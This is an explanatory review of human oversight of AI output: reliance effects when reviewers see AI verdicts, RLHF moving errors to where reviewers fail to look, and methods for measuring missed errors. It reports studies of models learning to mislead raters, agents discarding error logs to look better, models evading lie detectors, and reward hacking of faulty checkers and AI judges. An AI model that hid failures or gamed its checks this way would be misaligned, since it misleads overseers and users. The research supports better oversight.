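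People also have trouble judging an AI's strengths and weaknesses separately. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people predict how much water two fictional crops needed. They gave participants a simple rule for one crop but not for the other, and let them delegate either prediction to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people also used it less for the easier one, where its predictions were still the best possible. A programmer who has seen an assistant fail on business rules might start ignoring its sound advice on cryptography.

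Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate assistants built on large language models. Some asked people to create something, such as a text or an image, and teams did significantly better on these tasks than on decisions when compared with the better partner. Review is closer to a decision, and on decision tasks the teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27 standard deviations.

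### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues used the same material to test both combining separate judgments and showing people the AI's work. They collected 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

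The AI that checked these sentences was also a version of Gemini. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict among the correctly formatted runs. They used the share of those runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was more accurate when its runs agreed more, although such agreement was a poor guide to accuracy in Ding's test of GPT-4.1.

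#### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI assistant, averaged 75.1%. A majority vote among those who rated the same sentence was correct 80.6% of the time.

The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. Although people were less accurate than the AI overall, they were right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

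The gain is about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the cut-off on the same data, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences, although a range of cut-offs produced an improvement.

This method does not catch errors the AI makes confidently. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people, so about 125 errors never reached a human rater. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

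#### Showing people the AI's work

Next, the researchers divided new sessions among ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong | Right overall |
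|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most where the AI was right and did the most harm where it was wrong. Raters who saw this help misjudged about 55% of the sentences that the AI had misjudged, compared with 38.5% for unaided raters. Relying on the AI therefore raised their error rate on these sentences by about 16 percentage points, counting both false sentences they accepted and true ones they rejected. Shared difficulty also contributed to the overlap in errors, since unaided raters did about ten points worse on sentences the AI got wrong than on those it got right.

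There was no sign of a reliance effect when people saw only the search results and quotations. The small difference between 64.0% and 61.5% could be chance, but this display was the only one that significantly improved overall accuracy. Si and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with Wikipedia passages.

One reason may be that the AI sometimes found the right page but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who saw only the quotation could still draw the right one. Jain and colleagues classified the AI as right or wrong by its final verdict, so they could not tell how often the quotations were misleading. If an AI errs because its search finds only bad sources, showing raters the evidence without the verdict might do little to prevent them from making the same error.

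Several other measures failed to solve the problem. All the assisted groups had read warnings that the AI could be wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but without the reasoning also made raters less accurate where the AI was wrong. Another group saw one argument for the sentence's accuracy and one against, which neither misled nor helped them, perhaps because they had twice as much to read.

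The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, so some of the mistakes made without it probably came from a lack of effort. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than those who worked unaided.

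#### What practice changed

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the version with search results and quotations and opened it to all previous participants. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining the majority's verdicts with the AI's confident ones gave the study's best result, 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the human raters had no assistance.

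The quotations may not explain the full two-point gain, because many of these raters had probably practised in the earlier rounds. In a third round, again open to previous participants, unaided individuals averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining these unaided raters' majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3%.

In that round, search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters apparently had less to learn from the AI's quotations, but its verdicts could still mislead them. A developer who tests an assistant on new reviewers could therefore introduce a display that later makes the same reviewers less accurate.

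### Errors that differ only until the parties meet

Combining human and AI judgments raised accuracy in the first round because people were right about many sentences that the AI got wrong. The AI misjudged roughly 111 of the 280 sentences. An unaided rater would get about 68 of those right, compared with about 50 for a rater who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Showing raters the AI's output therefore removed part of the difference in errors that had made combining the judgments useful.

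Measuring people and AI separately therefore shows how well they could do together, but doesn't predict what will happen when one advises the other. The same limit applies to the peer-review results, because the human reviewers of those 82 papers did not start from the study's AI reviews. If they had, they might have adopted the AI's objections and left out some of their own, as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment may have done.

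The formula from Steyvers and colleagues shows how much accuracy a team can lose when the person sees the AI's answer first. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 85% of the time, and they work separately with a correlation of 0.33, combining their answers gives 92.5% accuracy. If seeing the AI's answer first raises her own accuracy to 88% but also raises the correlation to 0.71, combining their answers gives only 90.9%.

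Her judgments are now more accurate, but they are less useful as a second opinion. If her answer is final and isn't combined with the AI's, accuracy is 88%, which is higher than hers without help but lower than the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average when the AI outperformed the human.

Showing a reviewer the AI's answer can still be worth the loss of independence. If nobody can combine the two judgments well afterwards, for example because neither comes with a confidence rating, a reviewer who sees a good argument may use it better than a formula could. In the bird experiment, people who saw the AI's answers did much better than either people or the AI working alone.

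### Counting the same evidence twice

People who see an AI's answer also tend to misjudge how much it adds to what they already know, as the radiologists did in the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with Moehring published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, discusses why the AI did not make them more accurate on average. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of the more than 225 radiologists, so most would have improved by copying it.

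The radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's, so they did not ignore it. They were more accurate than without the AI when it confidently predicted a result, especially that a patient was healthy, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

Part of the reason is that they treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the chance at 40% for one of them. The AI's estimate is also 40%. If it is based on the same shadow, it tells her nothing new, and she should stay at 40%. But if she treats it as separate evidence, she will count the shadow twice. The shadow already raised the odds sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, and multiplying by six again gives 4:1, or 80%.

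The radiologists' other mistake, giving the AI too little weight, can have different causes. The radiologists estimated their own accuracy about correctly but underrated the AI's. In a second experiment that Moehring described, fact-checkers overrated their own information and sometimes overrode the AI even when it estimated a 95% chance that a statement was true.

Double counting is most dangerous for a code reviewer when both opinions are reassuring. Suppose that 10% of programs are faulty, and that finding nothing wrong on a first reading lowers the chance of a fault to 5%. The assistant has checked the same things and also puts the chance at 5%, so it is still 5%. But a reviewer who treats the two opinions as independent will put it at about 2.4%, and will therefore underestimate the value of another look by about half.

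## How training moves errors to where assisted reviewers do not look

In the examples so far, the overseen model kept making the same errors whatever its reviewers did. If the developer trains the model on the reviewers' judgments, its errors change. A program gets a low score if the assistant flags its comma bug, but a program with an unnoticed date bug scores as well as one without bugs. Training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of program that scored well, so it soon eliminates comma bugs but does little to reduce date bugs. This can happen even if the model can't detect the date bug or predict that reviewers will miss it.

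### A worked example

Developers usually don't train for approval alone. They also penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which helps to prevent it from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, use an objective of this common form:

expected approval − β × distance from the original model

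The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs. The penalty's weight is β, so a small β lets training change the model a lot.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This means that approval − β × log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives the standard formula:

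new probability ∝ old probability × exp(expected approval / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the results by their sum makes them add up to 100%. If β is 0.25 and reviewers approve one output 25 percentage points more often than another, training multiplies the ratio of the first output's probability to the second's by about 2.7.

Suppose that 80% of the model's programs are sound and reviewers always approve them. Another 10% have a comma bug, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and the last 10% have a date bug, which they catch 10% of the time. The approval rates are therefore 100%, 10% and 90%. With β = 0.25, the exponential factors are 54.6 for sound programs, 1.5 for comma bugs and 36.6 for date bugs.

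| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound programs | 80% | 92.0% |
| Programs with a comma bug | 10% | 0.3% |
| Programs with a date bug | 10% | 7.7% |
| All errors | 20% | 8.0% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 10% | 1.1% |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10% | 7.0% |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 50% | 13% |

The model has improved, and even date bugs are rarer. But the errors that reviewers catch have fallen by almost nine-tenths, while the errors that reach users have fallen by less than a third, so a developer who counted only caught errors would overestimate the improvement. Reviewers now catch a much smaller share of the errors, although they are as careful as before. They may become less careful, since people who seldom find errors tend to search less.

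The result depends heavily on how the reviewers' catches are split between the two kinds of bug. If they caught half of each kind, they would still catch 50% of all errors before training, but the same training would then cut total errors to 3.3% and missed errors to 1.6%. So an assistant that helps reviewers catch more comma bugs while they stop looking for date bugs could leave today's catch rate unchanged and make the next model worse. The risk is greater if the assistant comes from the overseen model's own family and overlooks the errors that model tends to make.

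### When false alarms make it worse

The example assumes that reviewers never reject a sound program. If false alarms instead cut the approval of sound programs to 85%, while reviewers still approve 90% of programs with a date bug, training favours the date bug over correct code. The share of programs with a date bug then rises from 10% to 13.2%. Total errors still fall, to 13.7%, because comma bugs nearly disappear.

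This happens only if false alarms are more common for sound programs than for programs with date bugs. That could be the case if handling the last day correctly takes extra lines that the assistant flags as suspicious. If false alarms led reviewers to reject 15% of all programs, regardless of their bugs, date bugs would fall to 8.1%.

### Human raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment with people, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF and had raters judge outputs from before and after training, without telling the raters which was which.

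In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model solved programming problems in Python. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

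For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments for this task and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

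| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | Wrong outputs judged correct, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The raters didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

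Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the rater's tests but failed most of the benchmark's tests. The trained model also wrote less readable code and made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. These results are consistent with training removing the errors that quick checks reveal and leaving the others.

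As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for true correctness, which for programs meant passing all the benchmark's tests. These models became more accurate, and raters' false approvals rose much less. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from the incomplete reward rather than from RLHF itself.

The raters had no AI assistant, and the programming interface blocked copying so that they couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. The experiment therefore supports the general mechanism but doesn't test the assisted case. An assistant might have caught many of the errors these raters missed. If the developer had then trained the model on assisted judgments, the remaining errors would have been those that both the assistant and the rater missed, and the experiment doesn't provide an estimate of how many there would be.

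### A dispute about the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code behind this experiment. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. Because the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

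Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading rewards, this time with the full text. They also used a newer base model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward and accuracy improved together. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text can't be the whole explanation for that pattern, and the original result is evidently fragile. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

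Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they had withheld the passages from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long articles.

This is a fair reason to study a judge who lacks the relevant text, but it narrows the finding. The reading task shows what can happen when the reward hardly depends on the truth. In ordinary RLHF the reward usually depends on the truth more than that, though it may depend on it almost as little for a class of error that an assistant and a reviewer both overlook.

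The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and they suggested that a tight limit on program length might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect. The programming task also resembles code review more closely, so it is the better evidence about what training does to bugs.

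### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the missing-information problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater sees only part of what an AI agent does during a task. The rater forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer whichever attempt seems better given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the agent to make its work look as good as possible to the rater.

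In one of their examples, an agent installs software. It can run the installation normally, and any error message will appear in the log the rater reads, or it can run a command that discards error messages. If the log contains no message, the rater must guess whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the empty log to one with an error. Training then teaches the agent to discard error messages, even though this makes the user worse off.

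Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such training can go wrong. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the work looks better than it is:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

The underestimation error is defined the same way, with the two values swapped. *Deceptive inflation* occurs if an agent looks better than a reference agent and has a higher average overestimation error. *Overjustification* occurs if an agent reduces the underestimation error but does worse work as a result. For example, it might fill the log with detail the user doesn't want, just to prove that it did the job.

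They proved that if the agent that looks best isn't the best, and the truly best agent doesn't look best, then at least one of these must occur relative to a truly optimal agent. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Despite the word "deceptive", the definition refers only to how good the work looks and how good it is, so an agent can meet it without intending to deceive.

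The theory doesn't include an assistant, but it can be informally extended to one. A reviewer who reads only the flagged lines is much like the rater with the incomplete log. The whole program is on her screen, but she hasn't read the line with the date bug, so her approval depends on what she believes about that line. If the assistant is usually right, she will believe the line is probably correct. The model could also learn the equivalent of overjustification, such as adding comments and checks that prevent false flags but make the program worse.

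A developer can in principle correct for what raters don't see. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the beliefs a simulated rater formed on seeing each log. In three of four small test cases, this produced the best behaviour where standard RLHF had not. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour, even with the rater's beliefs known exactly. With real reviewers, a developer would also have to find out what the reviewers assume about code they haven't read.

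### Training with a detector in the loop

Cundy and Gleave tested a setup closer to assisted review, although they simulated the reviewers. A model answered questions about facts it had been given, truthfully or with a lie. A lie detector read the original model's internal activity, and any answer it flagged went to a more expensive reviewer. Cheap reviewers judged the other answers and preferred lies. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

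With these rewards, a lie with an average chance of detection has a higher expected reward than the truth only if the detector catches fewer than one lie in three. But training can favour the particular lies that the detector misses, each of which earns twice the reward of the truth.

With GRPO, in which the model generates new answers during training and learns from their rewards, some models evaded the detector and lied in more than 85% of their answers. Others became honest if the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. With DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers and so explores less, the share of lies stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

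These simulated reviewers preferred undetected lies to the truth, whereas most reviewers presumably don't prefer a date bug to correct code and just fail to notice it. The experiment is therefore harsher than ordinary code review, and closer to the version of the worked example in which false alarms give faulty programs the advantage.

### Automated checkers with persistent faults

Researchers have more evidence on training in which a program or another AI system does all the checking. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the pattern of a checker's errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning. When Lv and co-workers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, a model's final score fell only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Errors that the model can learn to trigger do much more damage.

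In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built faults into a checker used to train a model on arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. A different fault made the checker accept wrong answers near the right one. They then removed half of the accepted range, so that wrong answers could pass only if they were too high (or only if they were too low). This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced a worse model, because its mistakes all pushed the model in the same direction.

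An assistant's blind spots also persist, so its average accuracy before training poorly predicts the effects of training against it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using an AI judge to score each answer against a checklist. Every 25 training steps, they took the checklist items the judge had newly begun to credit and asked three stronger models from different companies whether the answer deserved that credit.

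With a weak judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so more of the apparent improvement came from the judge's mistakes. With a stronger judge, the share showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. For example, the judge often gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement, and the model being trained produced more answers that benefited from this.

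On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge performed best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judge's own scores kept rising, so they did not reveal the decline.

#### A case in which the faults did not spread

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm from ordinary gaps in software tests. Zhang gave two groups of small coding models the same amount of training on the same 250 programming tasks. One group earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a different set of about 105 per task.

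The original tests accepted many programs that failed the larger set. In the main model family, Zhang judged that close to half of these programs were actually wrong. The gaps in the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but performance on new tasks was only 0.2 points worse than after training with the larger set, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. Wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes.

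The formula helps to explain this. If the tests always accept a certain wrong program, it gets the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. Zhang trained without a KL penalty, so the formula applies only loosely. Ordinary bugs that reviewers miss may behave the same way, in that training doesn't remove them but makes them more common only if the faulty work gets more approval than sound work.

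Zhang's models were tiny by current standards and trained for only 400 steps, although continuing to 800 steps showed no growth either. A more capable model might learn to exploit faults in the tests that it never exploited before training. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge also gave their model much more to exploit than a fixed set of tests did. Neither study involved people, so neither shows which result is more likely when a reviewer works with an assistant.

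### Retraining the assistant

The most direct reply to the selection argument is that the assistant can change too. A developer can search for errors it misses and retrain it on them, much as OpenAI trained CriticGPT on bugs an earlier critic had missed.

Suppose that half of the hard-to-catch errors in the worked example are rounding mistakes rather than date bugs. The developer discovers the date bugs and retrains the assistant until reviewers catch 90% of them. A second round of training, starting from the new model with the same β, cuts total errors from 8.0% to 2.8%, but about 96% of the remaining errors are rounding mistakes, which nobody has discovered yet. Retraining works only for errors that someone finds, so someone other than the reviewers who miss the rounding mistakes has to find them.

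Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which certain short strings of text could make an AI judge accept wrong answers. After the researchers retrained the judge on the strings they had found, the average number of wrong approvals during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by such approvals. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

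Developers may also have to retrain the assistant often. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mentions updating the judge's checklist during training as one way to reduce exploitation. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same researchers planted eight biases in AI judges, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. If training on reviewers' judgments changed models that quickly, updating the assistant once a year would be far too slow, though human feedback usually arrives more slowly than an AI judge's scores.

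### Limiting how hard one optimizes

A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Whether this helps depends on whether sound work earns the most approval. These are the total error rates in the worked example for several values of β:

| β | Reviewers approve all sound programs | Reviewers approve 85% of sound programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| 0.25 | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 17.1% |
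| 0.05 | 1.7% | 25.4% |

In the first column, stronger training always reduces bugs of both kinds. In the second, moderate training removes the comma bugs, but stronger training replaces sound programs with ones that contain date bugs. A developer therefore has to know how reviewers treat sound and faulty work before choosing β, and can't learn this from approval rates alone.

Another way to limit optimization is to stop early. Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible warning signal that doesn't need a better judge. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to certain answers with and without the checklist in its context. With the weak judge, the gap between these probabilities stopped closing partway through training. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the three stronger models rated the answers highest. The signal worked in four runs with one main model,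 so it still needs testing elsewhere, and it requires a written checklist.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide a fault instead of removing it. Developers therefore have reason to keep some checks out of the reward, so they can still see what the reviewers miss. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward, and measuring the checker's false approvals on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. The measurement at the end matters because an assistant's record of catching the old model's errors may not predict how well it catches the new model's. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote the answers became stronger.

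A separate check helps only if it can detect what the reward leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues' three stronger models, which played no part in training, exposed the weak judge's mistakes. But they used the same checklist, so they couldn't detect what it omitted. When AI judges compared answers without the checklist, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, even over a model trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

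Mixing a few trusted checks into the reward is only a partial remedy. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker at every tenth step was enough for models whose progress had only stalled. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the text that triggered the fault. If trusted checks are too expensive to run that often, they may be more useful as a separate measurement.

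For the charity's model, such a measurement could be a set of tests that are written from the specification and that neither the reviewers nor the reward uses. These should include gifts made on the first and last day of the year. In the worked example, reviewers reject only 1.1% of the trained model's programs, while complete tests would fail 8.0%. But the developer can't keep choosing between versions of the model by these tests, because that would select for errors the tests miss.

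## Measuring what people miss when the assistant misses

Tests written from a specification can show how many faulty programs get past review, but not whether reviewers would have caught the faults without an assistant. To find that out, a company needs errors whose locations it knows but the reviewers don't.

### Running a seeded-error study

Suppose a software company wants to know how its programmers handle the bugs its review assistant misses. It collects correct programs, plants a bug in some of them and records where each bug is. Working from a list of error types helps the company avoid planting only the few kinds that come to mind first. Litvak, for example, drew up 62 categories before planting errors in psychology papers.

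The company then runs the assistant on every program, with the settings its programmers normally use, and saves the output. Reviewers have to see this saved output, because the assistant might catch a bug on a second run that it missed on the first. To get 100 misses, the company has to plant 500 bugs if the assistant misses 20% of them and 1,000 if it misses only 10%, so better assistants take more work to study.

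The study should include some bugs that the assistant caught, since reviewers would soon stop trusting an assistant that was wrong about every program. It should also include programs without planted bugs, to show whether a group missed fewer bugs simply by rejecting more programs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, uses one clean copy of each paper for this purpose, alongside three copies with planted errors.

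Next, the company randomly assigns its programmers to work with or without the assistant. Both groups get the same programs, instructions and time. Someone who doesn't know which group a review came from decides whether it identifies the bug. A rule set in advance covers reviews that mark the right line but give the wrong reason.

In the earlier example of 1,000 errors, such a study would produce these miss rates:

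| | Errors the assistant caught | Errors the assistant missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with the assistant | 0% | 85% |
| Reviewers without the assistant | 35% | 59% |

The reliance effect is the difference between the two figures in the last column, or 26 percentage points. A company that tested only assisted reviewers would have just the first row. That row would look the same if the errors the assistant missed were so hard that unaided reviewers also missed 85% of them, in which case there would be no reliance effect. The company therefore couldn't tell whether assisted reviewers had almost stopped looking for errors the assistant didn't flag. For this reason, the 2004 mammography experiment also included readers who didn't see the computer's marks.

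Some studies already compare people working with and without an assistant. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, people with the assistant made 62% fewer errors on one legal requirement than people without it. That figure covers all the cases, whether the assistant was right or wrong. Measuring a reliance effect requires the same comparison on only the cases the assistant got wrong.

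### Using the same reviewers twice

The company could instead have every programmer review half of the programs with the assistant and the other half without it. The halves would be swapped for some programmers, so that each program appears in both conditions but nobody sees it twice. This *within-reviewer* design compares each person's results with the assistant to their own results without it, so it doesn't matter if one group has better programmers.

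The weakness is that habits can carry over. A programmer who has just spent two hours with the assistant may search less thoroughly when it is gone, which would make the reliance effect look smaller than it is. Having half of the programmers start without the assistant helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem if working with the assistant changes habits more than working without it does. Assigning programmers to separate groups avoids carry-over within the study, but not the habits they bring from everyday work.

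### How many judgments are enough

If reviewers miss a proportion *p* of the errors in *n* independent judgments, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a miss rate near 50%, 385 judgments give a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points. Each group needs that many judgments, counting only those of errors that the assistant missed. The reliance effect is the difference between the two groups' miss rates, so it combines the uncertainty in both. Its margin would be about 7 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 770 judgments per group.

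The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but a careful programmer will do well on many programs and a careless one badly on many. When each reviewer makes *m* judgments, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 20 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The company then needs about 1,117 judgments per group instead of 385, or 56 programmers instead of 20. Two separate groups would therefore take 112 programmers. A within-reviewer study could estimate the reliance effect just as precisely with about 35, each judging ten missed bugs with the assistant and ten without. (This assumes that the assistant affects everyone equally and that no habits carry over.)

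Judgments also cluster by bug, since nearly all reviewers miss certain bugs. Suppose that miss rates for individual bugs have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A study with only 20 bugs can estimate the average miss rate for bugs of that kind to within about 11 points at best, even with thousands of reviewers. With 100 bugs, the limit is about 5 points.

This problem matters less for the reliance effect because both groups review the same bugs, so a bug that is hard for everyone raises both miss rates. But the assistant's silence may do more harm on some bugs than on others, and a study needs many different bugs to average out that variation.

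### Estimating a total from two lists

A company may also want to know how many real bugs remain in a program, where nobody has a list of the right answers. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. In software inspection, one inspector's finds play the role of the marked animals and a second inspector's finds are the second catch. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and its simplest formula is:

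estimated total = A's finds × B's finds / finds in common

Suppose a program contains 100 errors. Checker A finds 80 and checker B, working separately, finds 60, including 48 that A also found. B therefore found 60% of the 80 errors A found. If B finds 60% of all errors, the 60 it found imply a total of 100. Together, A and B found 92 different errors, so about eight remain.

Now let A be an AI assistant whose flags the reviewer can see. She accepts all 80 and adds three of her own, for a total of 83. All 80 of the assistant's finds are also on her list, so the formula gives 80 × 83 / 80 = 83, which implies that no errors are left when 17 remain. The formula puts her detection rate at 100% because it counts the errors she read on the assistant's list as ones she found herself. She found only 15% of the 20 errors the assistant missed.

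Sharing the list can also distort the estimate in the other direction. If the company tells her to report only errors that the assistant hasn't flagged, the two lists don't overlap and the formula divides by zero.

When the same errors are hard for both checkers, the estimate is too low, even if the checkers have no contact. Both tend to find the easy errors, and the large overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. In the example of 1,000 errors and two separate checkers, the assistant finds 800 and the reviewer 600, with about 518 in common. The formula gives a total of about 927. The two have found about 882 between them, so the estimated number remaining is about 45, while the true number is about 118.

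Experiments with known defects show the same bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used NASA professionals' inspections of eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Several versions of the method, including some that allow for differences in how hard defects are to find, generally underestimated the total. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough to meet the researchers' standard. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) also found underestimation and proposed a correction based on experience from earlier inspections.

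A rough estimate can still help a team decide whether to reinspect something. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a review which found that inspections catch only 57% of defects on average. They simulated pairs of inspectors and found that a version of the formula adjusted for small samples led to better decisions than never reinspecting. Their inspectors worked separately, so a team with an AI assistant would need a list that the reviewer made before seeing any flags.

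### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports plant fake threats in live work using *threat image projection* software, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the security officer reports a threat, the software shows whether it was fake, and if it was, she examines the bag again without it. If she misses the fake, the software displays a message saying so, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

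Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this with 1–4% of bags. They analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items past the officers.

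Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item in the covert tests. However, officers caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fakes. Scores on the fakes are therefore a reasonable way to compare officers or track changes in performance, but they overstate the share of real threats that officers catch.

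About 100 fake threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers, as long as the average officer caught fewer than 90% of the fakes. As scores rose and officers became harder to tell apart, the same reliability required up to 189 fakes. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual, which required an average of 214 fakes.

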